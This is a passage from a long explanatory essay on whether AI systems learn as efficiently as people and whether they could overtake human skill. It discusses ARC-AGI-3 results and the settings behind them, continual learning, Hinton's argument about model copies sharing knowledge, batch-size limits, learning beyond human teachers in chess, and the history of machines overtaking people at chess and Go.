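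The standard setup is fairer for ranking models against each other because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes. Astra's success was still expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

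### The dispute over settings

The argument about memory began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the model scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction.

OpenAI probably measured Sol's 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. It said the score had tripled, and 38.3% is about three times the 13.3% that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report for Sol on those games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Sol's official score is 7.8%, about a fifth of 38.3%. The 38.3% therefore doesn't show that Sol beat Opus 5, although news reports compared it with Sol's official score and Opus 5's 30.2%.

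Chollet partly accepted OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and they weren't developed for this test. He rejects software that was built to solve the test or that contains knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups and labels them.

The labels matter because many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different setups and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

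### Faster learning, better training or better tools?

Changing the setup while keeping the model fixed shows how much the surrounding software contributes. Astra gained about 36 percentage points at maximum effort from better memory alone. Software written for particular games can raise scores even more. With a program designed by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked in the first game but not in the second, so the result reveals little about how the model learns.

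Other software helps a model in a more general way. Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, has a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. The researchers report a score of about 99% on the public games, using two Anthropic models without changing their parameters. ARC Prize hasn't verified this score, and the researchers reran the low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. Designers of such software can also study the public games in advance, so ARC Prize refuses to treat scores on them as evidence of general ability.

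When a newer model does better in the same setup, the software can't be the reason, but the model may have trained on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited its score to stronger reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results that point to training on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

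One would expect a player who has seen many such games to know the rules before the first move. Opus 5's knowledge of the rules doesn't prove that Anthropic trained it on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, and Ning's test cannot identify the training data. In Chollet's terms, though, the model needed less experience partly because it had more prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience exactly but doesn't measure prior knowledge.

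With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

Counting actions favours models in one respect. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score does not count computation between moves. Human testers, by contrast, had little reason to think for a minute when they could test an idea with one click, because the foundation paid them five dollars for each game they solved and nothing for using few moves. They might have needed fewer actions if each one had reduced their pay. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also objects that an efficient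 solution does not show how well a system adapts when the problem changes.

There is good evidence that Astra can work out a small, unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical successful player. It is unknown how much of this comes from learning ability and how much from practice on related puzzles. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and stresses that its games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

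### Other tests on the same task

The number of actions a player takes doesn't show how their learning progressed, so Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they played (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026). The study covers 144 completed games by 64 people on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, and 250 runs by language models on the same games. The researchers catalogued 354 rules and added code to the games to detect when each rule first took effect. They then used a language model to judge from speech and behaviour when the player first understood each rule. They checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 97.

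People took an average of 90.8 actions from first meeting a rule to recognising it, while models with supporting software took 24.4. Once they had recognised all the relevant rules, people needed another 95.1 actions to finish a level and models needed 49.2. Models also anticipated a rule before it took effect in 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 4% for people.

These figures count only people who finished, which makes the human results look better. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues told participants that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and someone may understand a rule long before mentioning it. A model that writes out its reasoning leaves a more complete record, which may also help explain why the researchers found 593 false conclusions in 119 successful model runs and only 15 in the 144 human ones. Both groups corrected about three quarters of their false conclusions.

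People and models explored differently. When people acted to gain information, 41% of their actions were attempts to see what would happen, with no particular idea in mind, compared with 11% for models. People were also more likely to settle for a rough account of a rule, such as "the enemy follows my path", where a model might record the enemy's exact route and timing. A rough account is enough in many situations, and it may be the only one possible in a world too complicated to model cell by cell.

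Earlier models did much worse on similar tests. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) compared 517 people with three frontier models in small grid worlds, some with hidden states or random events, and the people did better. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested seven models on 100 games based on popular app-store titles, and the best model scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of them. Both studies are weak evidence about the best models now, because they came before Astra and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so quickly.

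In a 2023 experiment by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, a person and several models tried to learn Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia, from one grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences. Translations were scored out of 100 for how closely they matched the correct ones. When translating into Kalamang, the person scored 57.0 and the best model scored 45.8. A year later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

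One student is a small sample, and the model may not have learned from the book the way a student would. In a paper presented in 2025, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the grammatical explanations from the example sentences and found that nearly all of the benefit to the models they tested came from the sentences. A human learner, by contrast, can read that a language puts verbs last and apply the rule to any sentence.

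Researchers once made such comparisons with Atari games, using programs with no prior training. DeepMind's 2015 system practised each game for about 38 days of playing time, while the human tester had about two hours. By 2021, a program called EfficientZero could beat the average human score after two hours of play. Those programs learned by adjusting their parameters, and most of what they learned about one game was useless in the next.

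### Learning that lasts

Language models learn the games of ARC-AGI-3 in context, from the prompt, their notes or their retained reasoning. Once the operator clears the record of a finished game, Astra retains nothing from it. A person who has played nine such games in an afternoon may play the tenth better, but a model starts the tenth as it started the first unless someone has saved its notes.

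Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment, and retaining what is learned, without losing earlier abilities. The obvious method is to keep training the model on whatever it encounters, but this can destroy those earlier abilities. The tiny flat-price model, with parameters *a* and *b*, helps explain why. If engineers train it on prices in Lisbon and then only on prices in Oslo, training moves *a* and *b* until they fit Oslo, and the predictions for Lisbon go wrong. A language model has billions of parameters, more than enough to fit both cities. But many tasks share the same parameters, and nothing in the new examples keeps those parameters suited to earlier tasks.

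In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it rapidly lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but learning to add two does not usually make them forget how to add one.

Mixing old examples into the new training reduces forgetting, but the more old material is included, the more computation the training takes. Other methods limit which parameters can change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Jessy Lin and colleagues, tested a model that contains a large table of memory slots. For each new fact, training updates only the slots that the fact activates much more strongly than ordinary text does. The researchers taught the model new facts, then measured its score on general-knowledge questions it could answer before. Training all the parameters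 cut the score by 89%, and a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters cut it by 71%. Updating only the selected memory slots cut it by 11%, and the model learned just as many new facts.

An 11% loss would still be serious if it recurred with every batch of facts, and the model was far smaller than a frontier model. But the result shows that changing the parameters doesn't inevitably cause forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less when they learn a task by trial and error than when they learn it by imitating correct answers, even if they end up equally good at it.

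Besides forgetting old knowledge, models can learn poorly from what they are trained on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing the text. It answered 33.5% correctly. When the model first rewrote each passage as a set of implications, using a method it had learned by trial and error, accuracy rose to 47.0%. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it took in more. A model with the passage in its prompt would not have this problem, which is one reason companies rely so much on context.

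### Do models need lasting learning?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to replacing human workers. In a June 2025 essay, he compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. Each student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next. No set of instructions would let a beginner play well, because playing depends on listening to oneself and adjusting. Patel argued that employees similarly become valuable by building up context, noticing their own failures and making many small improvements over months.

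Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier. He thought that what models learn in training and what they can take in from a long context might be enough. A context of a million tokens holds about 500 hours of reading and listening, or a month of waking life, at the rate Patel uses for people, 2,000 words an hour.

On the same assumption, a year of office work, at 2,000 hours, comes to about four million tokens, so it would not fit. Models also use long contexts less reliably than short ones. In *Context Rot* (2025), the database company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they did worse as the input grew longer, even on simple tasks. A worker's notes can be much shorter than a transcript of everything she has heard, but someone has to decide what to keep.

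On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did much worse when it had only its own notes, even in games that people finish in minutes, which supports Patel's point that written instructions lose something. But Astra almost never failed when the software retained and compressed its reasoning, even though its parameters didn't change. Good context management can therefore replace lasting learning for a short task. METR's measurements suggest that this is already true of some software tasks of 16 hours or more.

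Patel's argument is about what a worker learns over months, which none of these tests measure. A direct test would give a model and a new employee the same job for six months, let both keep notes, and compare how much each improved between the first month and the last.

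## Could machines outlearn people without learning more efficiently?

A learner who learns less from each example can still end up knowing more, given enough examples or enough time to think about them. Several arguments that machines could overtake people, the best known of which is Hinton's, rely on advantages of this kind. These arguments could hold even if machines never matched human sample efficiency and no growth curve were exponential.

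### Copies that share what they learn

A digital model is separate from its hardware, so a company can run exactly the same model on thousands of machines. In a podcast excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes how such copies can learn together:

1. Each copy studies different data.
2. Each copy works out how it would change its parameters to absorb what it has seen.
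3. The copies exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average.
4. The copies are identical again, and each has benefited from the experience of all the others.

He adds that if the copies have a trillion parameters, they exchange on the order of a trillion bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) reports his estimate that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits. A trillion bits would then fill ten billion sentences, and a person speaking one every five seconds, day and night, would need almost 1,600 years to say them all.

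People must rely on sentences because their knowledge lies in the connections between particular neurons, and no two brains have the same ones. Hinton calls this mortal computation, since the knowledge dies with its hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, he explains that a younger learner can acquire such knowledge only by imitating an older one, which is slow and painful. Engineers could also build mortal computers from analogue chips that exploit their own physical quirks. These would use very little power, but nobody could copy what one chip had learned onto another. Digital computers can share knowledge easily, but this requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing.

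The changes the copies propose can't contain more information about the world than the data they studied, so a trillion bits overstates how much they learn from each other. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is about 2.8 bits per token. If copies of such a model read ten million tokens between exchanges, they have at most about 28 million bits of new information to share. The other bits only specify how to adjust each of the trillion parameters.

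Even so, 28 million bits equals 280,000 of Hinton's sentences, and every copy receives all of it. Counting bits also undervalues some sentences. "That mushroom is poisonous" is short, but it spares the listener a poisoning that someone else has already suffered.

### Where more copies stop helping

Companies already train frontier models much as Hinton describes. The method saves time but not data. If a skill takes a million examples to learn, a thousand copies might learn it in a thousandth of the time by studying a thousand examples each and sharing what they learn, but together they still need a million examples. Sharing therefore doesn't narrow the data gap between models and people.

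The time saved also has a limit. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, studied how training speed depends on the batch size, the number of examples that all the copies together process before each update. Every example pulls the parameters in a slightly different direction. In a small batch the average pull is mostly noise, so extra examples improve the update a lot, but they hardly change it once the batch is large enough for the average to be accurate.

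The turning point is the critical batch size. If *r* is the actual batch size divided by the critical one, their result can be written as

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + 1/r),

examples needed = minimum examples × (1 + r).

| Batch size compared with the critical size | Updates compared with the minimum | Examples compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
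| 10 times | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times | 1.01 | 101 |

If a company at the critical size increases its number of copies a hundredfold, it will finish in about half the time but need about fifty times the data. Beyond the critical size, sharing makes learning less sample-efficient.

McCandlish and colleagues had estimated the limit on batch size indirectly, from the amount of noise. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly on two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the indirect estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. The limit started near zero, rose quickly during training and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They trained the smaller model with 43% fewer updates and no loss of quality by starting with small batches and doubling the batch size as the limit rose.

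The limit also grows with the amount of data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, fitted formulas that imply the limit triples when both model and data grow tenfold, but rises only about 22% when only the model does. There is still a limit, though. *Power Lines* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to train Google's language model BERT faster, in which doubling the batch from about 8 million to 17 million tokens brought no speed-up. The paper's formula puts the limit for that model at 12 million.

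These limits leave Hinton's copies with a large advantage over people. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person would need about a year and a half of waking life to take in 17 million tokens, while every copy absorbs them in one update. Because updates must happen one after another, they also cap the size of the training run a company can finish in a given time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts this cap at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² operations, at least 30,000 times the roughly 10²⁶ that Suleyman gives for a frontier model.

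### What copies in use share today

Hinton also made a stronger claim in May 2023, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This fairly describes copies during training, but it is mostly untrue of the copies people use. Their parameters normally stay fixed between releases, so what one copy works out in a conversation stays in that conversation or in its notes. A company can train the next model on some of these conversations, but then the lesson arrives months later. Copies can also pass each other notes, which are as limited as any other sentences, although a thousand copies can read the same note at once.

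One exception is Cursor's code-completion model. In September 2025, the software company described updating it several times a day, based on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. This is close to what Hinton describes, but it works because millions of users give the same simple signal. A law firm's assistant, by contrast, learns from confidential files, and the firm would not want their contents to reach its competitors' assistants.

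Copies that work separately for months would also have trouble merging their knowledge. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat as *c* × *d* × floor area. One copy learns *c* = 1 and *d* = 4, and another learns *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Both multiply the area by 4, so they predict the same prices. Averaging their parameters makes *c* and *d* both 2.5, so the merged model multiplies the area by 6.25. Training avoids this problem by averaging the copies after every update, before their parameters can diverge.

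### Training once, using many times

Even if copies of a model don't share what they learn on the job, they all start with everything it learned in training, whereas a person's education serves only that person. About 130 million children are born each year. If each takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, as Patel estimates, one year's children take in 26 quadrillion tokens, or 260 times as much as a model trained on 100 trillion. Humanity as a whole therefore learns less efficiently than any one person. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because children would listen and talk even if they had nothing to learn.

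The same reasoning applies to a single trade. If a model needs 10,000 times as much experience as a person, training it uses less experience overall when more than 10,000 people would otherwise have to learn the trade. For a skill that a million people need, the model uses 1% as much experience as they would in total. An inefficient learner can therefore be a good choice for bookkeeping, which many people have to learn, but a poor one for repairing a particular cathedral's organ, which very few do.

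A task can be rare for one person without being rare overall. Hinton's example, in Brown's report, is a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so notices patterns that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. If a disease affects one person in a million, the doctor with a thousand patients will probably never see a case, while the other will have seen about a hundred. This advantage disappears if only fifty cases have ever occurred, or if hospitals cannot pool their records.

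Reuse is less beneficial when tasks change fast, because the company has to train the model again. If tax rules change every year, a model that needs a thousand worked examples of each new rule may be out of date for most of the year, while an accountant can read the rule and apply it. A model that can apply a new rule after reading it in the prompt avoids this problem, so the gain from reuse depends partly on how well the model learns in context.

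Slow experiments also limit what a fast machine can learn. With enough fields, it could run many crop trials at once, but it would have to wait for the harvest before using the results to choose the next seed.

Reuse also multiplies mistakes. A doctor's wrong belief harms some of her own patients, but the same error in a model recurs in every hospital that uses the model.

### How much could an ideal reasoner learn from a little data?

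Sharing and reuse make up for inefficient learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued instead that learners could be far more efficient than people. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140. Stars start to change brightness in a pattern that scientists recognise as a picture from another world. They have years to study each picture before the next arrives, so they work out much of the other world's physics from very few pictures. They eventually learn that their own universe is a simulation run by the senders, who think far more slowly than humans do.

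Yudkowsky uses the story to answer people who say there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data. He agrees, but thinks the limit is very high. A single bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one of about a million equally likely explanations. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

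One objection is that no real machine can carry out Yudkowsky's ideal, Solomonoff induction. This mathematical procedure considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Even at a length of 100 bits, about as long as a 12-letter word, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs. That is over 10,000 times the number of operations used to train a frontier model. A real learner has to ignore almost all possible explanations, so it may never consider the right one, even if the data would have confirmed it.

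The other objection is that a few pictures fit too many theories. In a video shot at 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen about two centimetres by the third frame. General relativity changes the predicted distance by roughly one part in a billion, a difference smaller than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect this, and Newton's theory explains the same pictures more simply. The blogger titotal makes a similar objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's literal claim, which is only that the reasoner would consider relativity. The reasoner would need better instruments or different observations to find out whether relativity was true.

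The story's claim that a learner could be more efficient than people is more convincing than its claim about learning physics from a webcam. Even after a lesson, Koedinger's typical student needed about seven attempts to master a skill, while a learner who understood the rule at once and never slipped would need none. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 with fewer moves than people, which also suggests that human efficiency is not a limit, at least in small games with fixed rules.

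### Do human teachers set a ceiling?

Language models first learn by predicting what people wrote, so it may seem that they can't become better than the writers.

But people also write down things they don't understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night. A model trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do best if it discovered the laws that govern the planets, which Brahe never did. Its training would therefore reward it for understanding more than he did.

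The example shows that predicting human text does not in principle limit a model's ability, but not that current training methods find such laws. The same page mentions studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Much human text also records people's decisions rather than measurements, and a perfect imitator of those decisions would copy their mistakes.

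Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model could play chess better than the players it learned from. They trained three small language models on written records of online games, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. Each model learned only from games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third.

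The result depended on a setting called temperature, which determines how the model chooses among possible moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, while the others split evenly between six different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as people do, so it finds the best one 40% of the time. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the figure to 73%. Close to zero, the model always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from.

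At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, so the 1000 model was nearly 500 points stronger than any player it had learned from. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions in which the vote avoided a serious mistake.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its teachers' moves were less varied. Random slips may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor its teachers' most common move, which makes its play worse when that move is a mistake. If 30% of players find the best move and 50% fall into the same trap, a model at temperature 1 falls into the trap half the time, while a model near zero does so every time. The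 researchers stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also surpass each of its teachers by learning different things from different people. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts about fictional people and places, so the models could not already know them. Simulated experts, each knowing only some of the facts, wrote the training text.

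When 100 experts each knew a random fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The errors were scattered across many wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most common even if only about twenty experts gave it. In another test, non-experts shared the same misconceptions, but experts wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

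The hardest test required the model to connect facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know where a composer was born, and another might know which river runs through that town. When asked directly for the river at the composer's birthplace, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it could write down the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues note that their experiments do not cover the discovery of new skills. A model that knows everything its teachers know and connects it all correctly surpasses any individual, but it still relies on what people have found out.

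### Practising against checkable answers

A model can go further if it can check its own attempts without asking a person. Go-playing programs did this by playing against themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton expects the same in mathematics, where a model can propose its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. Hinton predicts that AI will outdo the best mathematicians within a decade. On the day he spoke, he was delighted by news that an AI had proved a theorem of Paul Erdős's using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply, so a vote among mathematicians could not have produced the proof.

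Human data still matter for this kind of practice, because a model can learn from it only if some of its attempts succeed. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, a thousand attempts give the model about ten solutions to learn from, but if only one in a billion is correct, they will almost certainly give it none. Imitating people can make the first successes likely enough for practice to begin, without determining how far the model can then improve.

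Hinton thinks that language models can also improve without new data by looking for contradictions in what they believe. If a model reaches a conclusion that conflicts with another of its beliefs, the conflict shows that something needs correcting. In mathematics, the model can then go back through the proof and find the mistake. Elsewhere, a contradiction may not show which belief is wrong. For example, a model might believe both that a drug has no side effects and that it often makes patients faint. The model would need more evidence about the patients to decide between the two.

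## What have past overtakes looked like?

Machines overtook people at chess and Go years ago, so both games are historical tests of the growth-curve argument, according to which machine skill should accelerate past a slowly rising human level. Chess is the easier test because people and programs have ratings on the same kind of scale.

### Fifty points a year

From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs using thousands of games the programs played against each other on standard computers. It used games against people to match these ratings to the human scale. In the table, the program's rating is from the end of the year and the person's is from January. The last column applies the Elo formula to the difference between the two ratings.

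| Year | Best program | Top-rated person | Person's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1827 | 2715 | 99% |
| 1990 | 2138 | 2800 | 98% |
| 1995 | 2306 | 2805 | 95% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 2851 | 80% |
| 2005 | 2808 | 2804 | 49% |
| 2010 | 3227 | 2810 | 8% |
| 2015 | 3334 | 2862 | 6% |
| 2020 | 3573 | 2872 | 2% |

Chess programs gained 479 Elo points in the first ten years, 502 in the next ten and 526 in the ten after that. The top human rating rose by only 157 points over the full 35 years. The programs therefore improved linearly on the Elo scale, and they overtook people because their ratings rose about eleven times as fast.

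Results changed much less evenly than ratings. The best human player's expected score against the programs fell from 99% to 95% between 1985 and 1995, then from 80% to 8% between 2000 and 2010, although the programs were improving only about a third faster than in the 1990s. jzhao.xyz's *step changes from steady progress* explains that results against a fixed rival follow an S-curve, so years of steady improvement barely change them while the rival is far ahead. Anyone who judged the programs by their results against champions would have had little warning of the overtake.

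The rise in ratings was also less smooth than the table suggests. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, found a jump in 2008 worth four years of progress, but none between 1984 and 2018 worth ten or more. The top rating rose by 303 points in 2008 and by only 3 over the next five years. The Swedish association had moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, came out. The average program gained about 120 points at the time, so part of the jump came from the new hardware.

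Exponentially better computers account for only some of the steady rise in chess programs' ratings. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested versions of the program Stockfish and attributed 30 to 50% of the rating gains to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. The tests used fast games, so the split may differ in slower ones. In 2009, a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of what IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had searched twelve years earlier.

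### When did machines pass the champion?

The most famous match in this history took place in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov had won their first match 4 to 2 in February 1996, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Deep Blue used special hardware. At the end of 1997, the best program on the Swedish rating list, running on an ordinary computer, was still rated nearly 400 points below Kasparov.

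Six games are too few to establish who is stronger. If Kasparov had been 100 rating points stronger than Deep Blue, and each game had a 50% chance of being a draw, he would still have lost a six-game match about 9% of the time. The next few matches between champions and programs were close. Vladimir Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002, Kasparov drew two matches in 2003, and Kramnik lost 4–2 to a later version of Deep Fritz in 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the overtake to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 and passed Kasparov's record of 2851.

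Other players had fallen behind much earlier. By the end of 1968, the program Mac Hack VI had a rating of 1529, about the average for American tournament players. In 1981, another program reached master level, and in 1988 Deep Thought became the first program to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Machines took about 38 years to go from the level of the average tournament player to that of the world's best. AI Impacts estimates that the climb from beginner to superhuman level took about 49 years, starting in 1957, but its figure for 1957 comes from a chart whose sources it could not find.

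Individual people have improved at chess much faster than programs have. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* plots the ratings of Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen over their careers beside those of programs. Carlsen rose from about 2060 at the age of ten to 2810 at nineteen, whereas the best programs took about 16 years to cover the same range. But every child has to start from the rules, without the head start that a new program gets from the last one's code.

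### Go and 29 million games

Progress in Go was far from steady, and the last part was very fast. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. On DeepMind's own Elo scale, the version of its program AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 was rated 3,144, and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described two years later, was rated 5,185. Chess programs needed nearly 40 years for a gain of that size. A forecast that extended the earlier trend in Go would probably have put the overtake much too late.

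AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. It won partly with moves that people would not have considered. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play one of them, move 37 of the second game. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89 games to 11.

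AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind report that the strongest version played 29 million games in 40 days. A professional who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000. AlphaGo Zero therefore became better than any person after roughly 500 times as many games as a person could play in a career. It learned in less time because it could play over 700,000 games a day, and its victory is not evidence that it learned more from each game.

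The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGo Zero, since a professional also studies what earlier players discovered. A million people playing one game a day would produce 29 million games in about a month, so humans have probably played more games than the program did, and they still play worse.

Even in Go, machines are not ahead in every situation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its games showed that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is slowly encircling a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. A professional would have stopped it easily. KataGo's high rating reflects ordinary games, in which nobody tries this strategy.

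### From three years to fifty

For several tasks, AI Impacts has chosen a low and a high human standard and counted the years between machines first reaching each. Its *Range of human performance* lists studies of chess, Go, draughts, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease. Summaries by AI Impacts (2020) give the following times, including one for ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

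| Task | Human range | Years to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best person | About 50 |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best person | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

The more recent crossings took less time, but the table is weak evidence that crossings are speeding up, because the ranges of human skill are so different. The best-known human scores on ImageNet come from two people. One practised thoroughly, labelled 1,500 images and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised less, labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. The gap in skill between them is much smaller than the gap between a beginner and a champion at chess.

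Such a table also includes only tasks on which machines have crossed the range, or nearly so. Tasks on which they are still behind have no crossing time yet, and omitting them makes the typical crossing look shorter than it is.

### "Horses"

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, gave three examples of sudden overtakes in *Horses*, a short essay from December 2025. He wrote that steam engines and their successors improved by about 20% a decade for two hundred years. For the first 120 years this had no apparent effect on horses, and then 90% of them disappeared within a generation. He described chess in the same way: "Progress in chess was steady. Equivalence to humans was sudden" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters*, 2026). His third example was his own job, where he had spent much of his time answering colleagues' questions until Claude took over most of that work within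 about six months. Claude now answers 30,000 questions a month.

His general point about chess is right, but his numbers need correcting. He wrote that programs gained 50 points a year, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. A player who scores 90% leads by 382 points, so reversing that score takes a gain of 764 points, or 15 years at that pace. On the Swedish list, the expected score of the world's best player fell from 89% to 7% between 1998 and 2008, but the programs gained 78 points a year in that period, partly because of the new computers. Most grandmasters had lost their lead by 2000. A grandmaster rated 2550 could expect to score about 42% against the best program on the list, and that July the program Deep Junior scored half the points against nine grandmasters in Dortmund.

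Horses also disappeared more slowly than the essay suggests. The number of horses and mules on American farms took about 45 years to fall by nearly 90%, from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Even when tractors were clearly better, each farmer had to find the money for one.

Engines that improve by 20% a decade improve exponentially, with a doubling time of about 38 years, while chess ratings rose in a straight line. Both replacements looked sudden because people choose between competitors and switch when one becomes slightly better or cheaper. A sudden replacement therefore does not show whether the underlying progress was exponential.

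The analogy has a larger weakness as a forecast for human work. Once tractors could plough more cheaply, horses had little other work to do. People can change jobs, and some of them will own the machines. Chess players kept their profession after 2006 because audiences want to watch people play. Accountants may not have the same protection, since few customers would pay extra for a tax return just because a person had filled it in.

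### Two tests that models passed quickly

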